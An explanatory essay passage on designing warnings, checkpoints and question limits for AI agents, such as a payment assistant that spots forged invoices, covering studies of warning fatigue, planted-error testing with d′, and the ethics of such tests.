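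Designers can make some irreversible actions briefly reversible, such as by holding an email for a minute before it goes out. This helps with mistakes that people notice quickly, such as a wrong attachment. It would do little against invoice fraud, because the owner may not learn of the mistake until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later.

Grouping reduces interruptions by asking about several actions at once, but if the groups are too large, an early error can spoil a lot of later work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in multi-step agent tasks in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. One participant also said that doing the work themselves would be better than checking every step.

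When something had gone wrong, people typically confirmed that there was an error, traced it to its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time for all this. A simpler version, which counts only checking and redoing, shows the tradeoff:

steps between checks = √(2C / (q × t))

Here *C* is the time a check takes, *q* is the chance of an error at each step and *t* is the time a step takes. If a check and a step each take 30 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, the user should check every ten steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, the user should check every 20 steps, so cutting the error rate to a quarter only halves the number of checks.

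In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Tasks took about 14% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 participants preferred them. The scheduling model minimises time and relies on the agent being able to redo its work, so it suits drafting a report better than paying bills. If one payment in a group of twelve has a changed account, the assistant should show it separately, because a single "approve all" button would hide the change.

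A simpler limit is a maximum number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that ask customers questions, such as which replacement product they want. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand by only about 16%.

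Zhang and colleagues scored questions by the effort they demand from the user, because asking someone to confirm their only order wastes more attention than asking for a preference only they know. Each question counted for one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human raters agreed with the scores 75% of the time about which took more effort. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers lowered the score by a further 13%.

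Another AI model simulated the customers in these tests, so the results can't show whether asking fewer questions keeps real people attentive. A strict budget would be dangerous for fraud warnings, since the assistant might use it up before finding a forged invoice. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that company policy requires, and a payment assistant would need a similar exception.

### Waiting for a better moment

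People pay less attention to a warning that interrupts them. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, asked 24 people in a brain scanner to memorise a seven-digit code and to accept or reject software according to rules they had just learned. When the warning appeared while they were holding the code in memory, they went against it 22.9% of the time. The rate fell to 8.8% when the warning came after they had recalled the code, close to the 7.4% for people who had no code to remember.

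The interruption also reduced activity in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that helps people recall facts. People whose activity fell more disregarded more warnings. Participants had passed a quiz on the rules, so many probably knew the right answer but failed to recall it while busy.

The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They told 856 online participants that the task would help build an archive of videos. Each person watched a short video, described it on another website and copied a code to get paid. At one of nine moments, a real Chrome message requesting permission to remove unwanted software appeared on the screen. It stayed there until the person responded or closed the page.

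| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the page | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the code | 87% |

People did better with messages shown at any of the moments between tasks than at any of the moments during one, even after the researchers adjusted for how long the message was visible. They did best when they were waiting and had nothing else to do.

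"Ignored" here means that people did not respond at all. Jenkins and colleagues counted clicking "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message on purpose, thinking it was malware. The table therefore shows whether people noticed the message, not whether they followed it. Each person also saw the message only once, so good timing might help less if it were repeated.

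Agents easily mistime warnings, because users start a job and then turn to something else. The assistant may discover the changed account while the owner is writing a quote for a customer. It can hold that payment, continue with the other invoices and show the warning once the owner has sent the quote.

Waiting to ask also risks wasted work when the rest of the job depends on the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) weighs the information an agent gains from a question against the drawbacks of asking, including the interruption. For example, if the owner's answer determines which of three suppliers to use, the assistant should ask before it spends an hour preparing orders for the wrong one.

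### Systems that learn when to add friction

The best moment and the best kind of friction differ between people, so some researchers train software to choose them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices earn the highest reward. Participants picked the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, the software could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request.

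The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied kinds of help and recorded how well they did. From these records, the software learned which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking, how much they already knew, and whether the AI's advice was reliable. People who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking rarely asked for help when they had to request it.

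In two further experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy consistently led to better decisions than the alternatives. The version trained to help people learn was less successful. It did better than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who got less enjoyment from thinking.

These results probably overstate what a real assistant could do. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers labeled each piece of AI advice as right or wrong, so the software could withhold the bad advice. An assistant that could already identify the forged invoices would not need the owner's help, and the researchers acknowledge that their setup is unrealistic.

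Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a language model to add friction to group conversations. It was trained to detect when members hold conflicting beliefs about their task and prompt them to re-examine the evidence, without giving them the answer. The training data came from two group exercises, a logic puzzle with cards and a task of working out the weights of coloured blocks.

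On the card puzzle, another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the new system's prompts above those of a basic trained version 75.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% to 70.8% for systems trained by other common methods. But GPT-4o had also written the example prompts used in training. No live group received the new system's prompts, so the test doesn't show whether they helped anyone solve the puzzle.

Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a conversation. They suggest allowing it only when the task is at risk, or at most once in a set number of remarks. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train a system to show similar restraint. The training rewards useful friction only when the risk is high, and penalizes the system each time it adds any friction. This is close to the interruption rule. However, if the measure of useful friction is wrong, the system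 will learn that error.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a similar assistant that estimates its user's mental limits, then decides whether to suggest an action, jog the user's memory or do nothing. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) found that pauses and questions improved task success, but it tested them on existing and simulated conversations. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found that AI facilitation improved the performance of real groups, and it left better timing of the interventions for later work.

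None of these tests shows whether a learning system would keep people attentive for months, because an AI judge doesn't get tired of warnings. One workshop might receive a single forged invoice in five years, so the system would have to estimate *p* from many customers' payments. To estimate *e* and *k*, its designers need to know whether people still catch mistakes.

### Why clicks and ratings aren't enough

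Designers can't tell from click-through rates whether users still notice warnings, because those rates also change when the assistant stores decisions or raises fewer false alarms. Satisfaction ratings are no better, since someone can enjoy using an assistant and still approve a forged invoice with it. In the experiment with AI devil's advocates, the people with the most accurate version rated their own performance lowest. Designers can still use ratings to judge whether users are likely to switch the warnings off.

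Testers can measure attention more directly by planting errors. They insert an action they know is wrong, such as a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, and record whether users stop it when warned. A second group gets the same error without the warning, because some people will spot it anyway. If 45% stop the payment with a warning and 5% without one, *e* is 0.4.

The tester should then repeat the comparison among people who have seen different numbers of warnings. If only 10% of those who have seen 50 warnings stop the payment when warned, and 5% still stop it without a warning this time, *e* has fallen to 0.05. The tester can estimate *k* from how fast *e* falls.

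The number of warnings people see before the error has to be random. Otherwise, the group that sees the error later may contain more people who click quickly, which is a possible problem in the Claude Code study. To avoid this, a tester can randomly assign each person in advance to see the error at either the fifth prompt or the fiftieth, and count the people who stop before reaching it.

If people in the group without a warning usually receive warnings, they may take the absence of one as a sign that the payment is safe, and catch fewer errors than people who never had warnings. A third group that never receives warnings would reveal this effect.

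Tests with planted errors give misleading results if the errors don't resemble real ones. A designer who writes both the warning and the test may unintentionally choose the frauds the warning handles best. It would be better for someone else to choose them, preferably from cases customers have reported.

### Telling danger from safety

The share of planted errors that people catch is not enough to show whether they still notice problems, because anyone can catch every error by refusing everything. Herley cites a paper on this problem by Anandpara and colleagues, *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*. People who have just read about phishing may reject more fake emails only because they reject more emails of every kind.

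Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each prompt arouses some degree of suspicion and that people refuse when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Suspicion varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and the curve for dangerous prompts should sit higher than the one for safe prompts. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

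d′ = z(share of dangerous prompts refused) − z(share of safe prompts refused)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 84% becomes about 1. If d′ is 0, people can't tell dangerous prompts from safe ones and refuse both equally often. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both refusal rates but leaves d′ the same.

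The first two rows of the table use figures from Claude Code, and the last two are invented for comparison.

| | Dangerous prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.2 |
| More suspicious, but no better at telling them apart | 50% | 22% | 0.8 |
| Better at telling them apart | 50% | 3% | 1.9 |

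For all testers, the calculation is −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78. The third row shows why the catch rate alone is misleading. A frightening message could raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% without improving anyone's judgement, and users would then refuse more than a fifth of their ordinary prompts.

The values of 0.8 and 0.2 are illustrations, because the two rates come from different populations. Paid testers saw the dangerous commands, while the 3% refusal rate comes from ordinary users working on their own projects. Those users may have refused some prompts because the command was dangerous or they had changed their minds about the task. The second row also assumes that people still refuse 3% of ordinary prompts after 50 of them, which the published figures don't show. A proper test would measure both rates in the same people at the same stage.

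The formula also breaks down when people refuse none or all of the prompts, since *z* is then infinite, so small samples need a correction. Because d′ treats both kinds of error alike, a designer deciding whether a warning is worth having still has to weigh the harm of a missed fraud against that of a delayed payment.

### How long should a test run?

A test should last until people have seen as many warnings as they would in ordinary use. In the app store experiment, students saw about 71 warnings over three weeks, and a test that stopped on the first day would have missed nearly all of the decline. Someone supervising a coding agent might see that many prompts in an afternoon, while the workshop owner, who might get one warning a week about a changed account, would need more than a year.

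Showing users a year's worth of warnings in one afternoon is quicker and can rule out bad designs, but it leaves no time for attention to recover with rest. The yellow text in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments failed after minutes of repetition, so there was little reason to test it for longer. Designers should test any design that passes for several more weeks, with a planted error after a weekend or holiday to see how much attention returns.

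The number of people tested matters as well as the time. If the share who catch a planted error falls from 17% to 5%, a test needs about 100 people at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% with the same probability requires about 350 people at each stage.

Planting many errors in each person's work may save money, but it changes the behavior being tested. If one prompt in a thousand normally involves danger and the test raises that to one in twenty, people will learn that the prompts are worth reading. A company with many users can avoid this by showing each person only one or two planted errors. If 500 people each see 100 prompts a week and one prompt in 200 contains a planted error, the company gets 250 results a week, while each person sees a planted error about once every two weeks.

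The planted error should also replace an ordinary prompt, because an extra prompt would use up some of the attention the test is supposed to measure.

### Is it fair to plant errors?

Planting errors deceives people, at least briefly, so the tester has to make sure they come to no harm. In the Claude Code study, the dangerous command never ran. A planted invoice needs more care because it can have effects outside the software. An owner who thinks it is real might accuse an honest supplier of fraud or delay a real order. The assistant should reveal the test as soon as the owner decides what to do about the invoice, before anyone acts on it.

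Buçinca and colleagues gave participants wrong advice on at least a quarter of the questions in the exercise study. An ethics board approved the experiments, and participants knew beforehand that the AI was still under development and prone to error. Jenkins and colleagues revealed less in advance because they wanted people to react naturally to the Chrome message. Afterwards, they explained the study's real purpose and gave participants a link to advice on what to do if the message appeared again.

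A company testing its own customers could ask for general consent, for instance by telling them that a few prompts in the next three months will be tests. The notice will make some people more careful, so the measured catch rates may be too high, but comparisons between groups remain useful as long as every group gets the same notice. Customers should be able to refuse without losing any features, and the company should not withhold real fraud warnings from anyone for the experiment.

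Employees are in a weaker position because they may not feel free to refuse a test their employer wants. The employer could agree to see only group results and not to discipline anyone who misses an error. If individual scores affect pay or promotion, employees have a reason to reject anything that looks unusual, and the test will again measure fear.

People who miss a planted error also need a clear explanation. Some employees in the phishing studies thought the lesson page had protected them from a real attack. A message such as "This was a test. No money has moved, and the assistant did not block a real fraud" would prevent that misunderstanding. The message should also show the detail that made the invoice suspicious, since the owner just approved it and may want to know what to look for.
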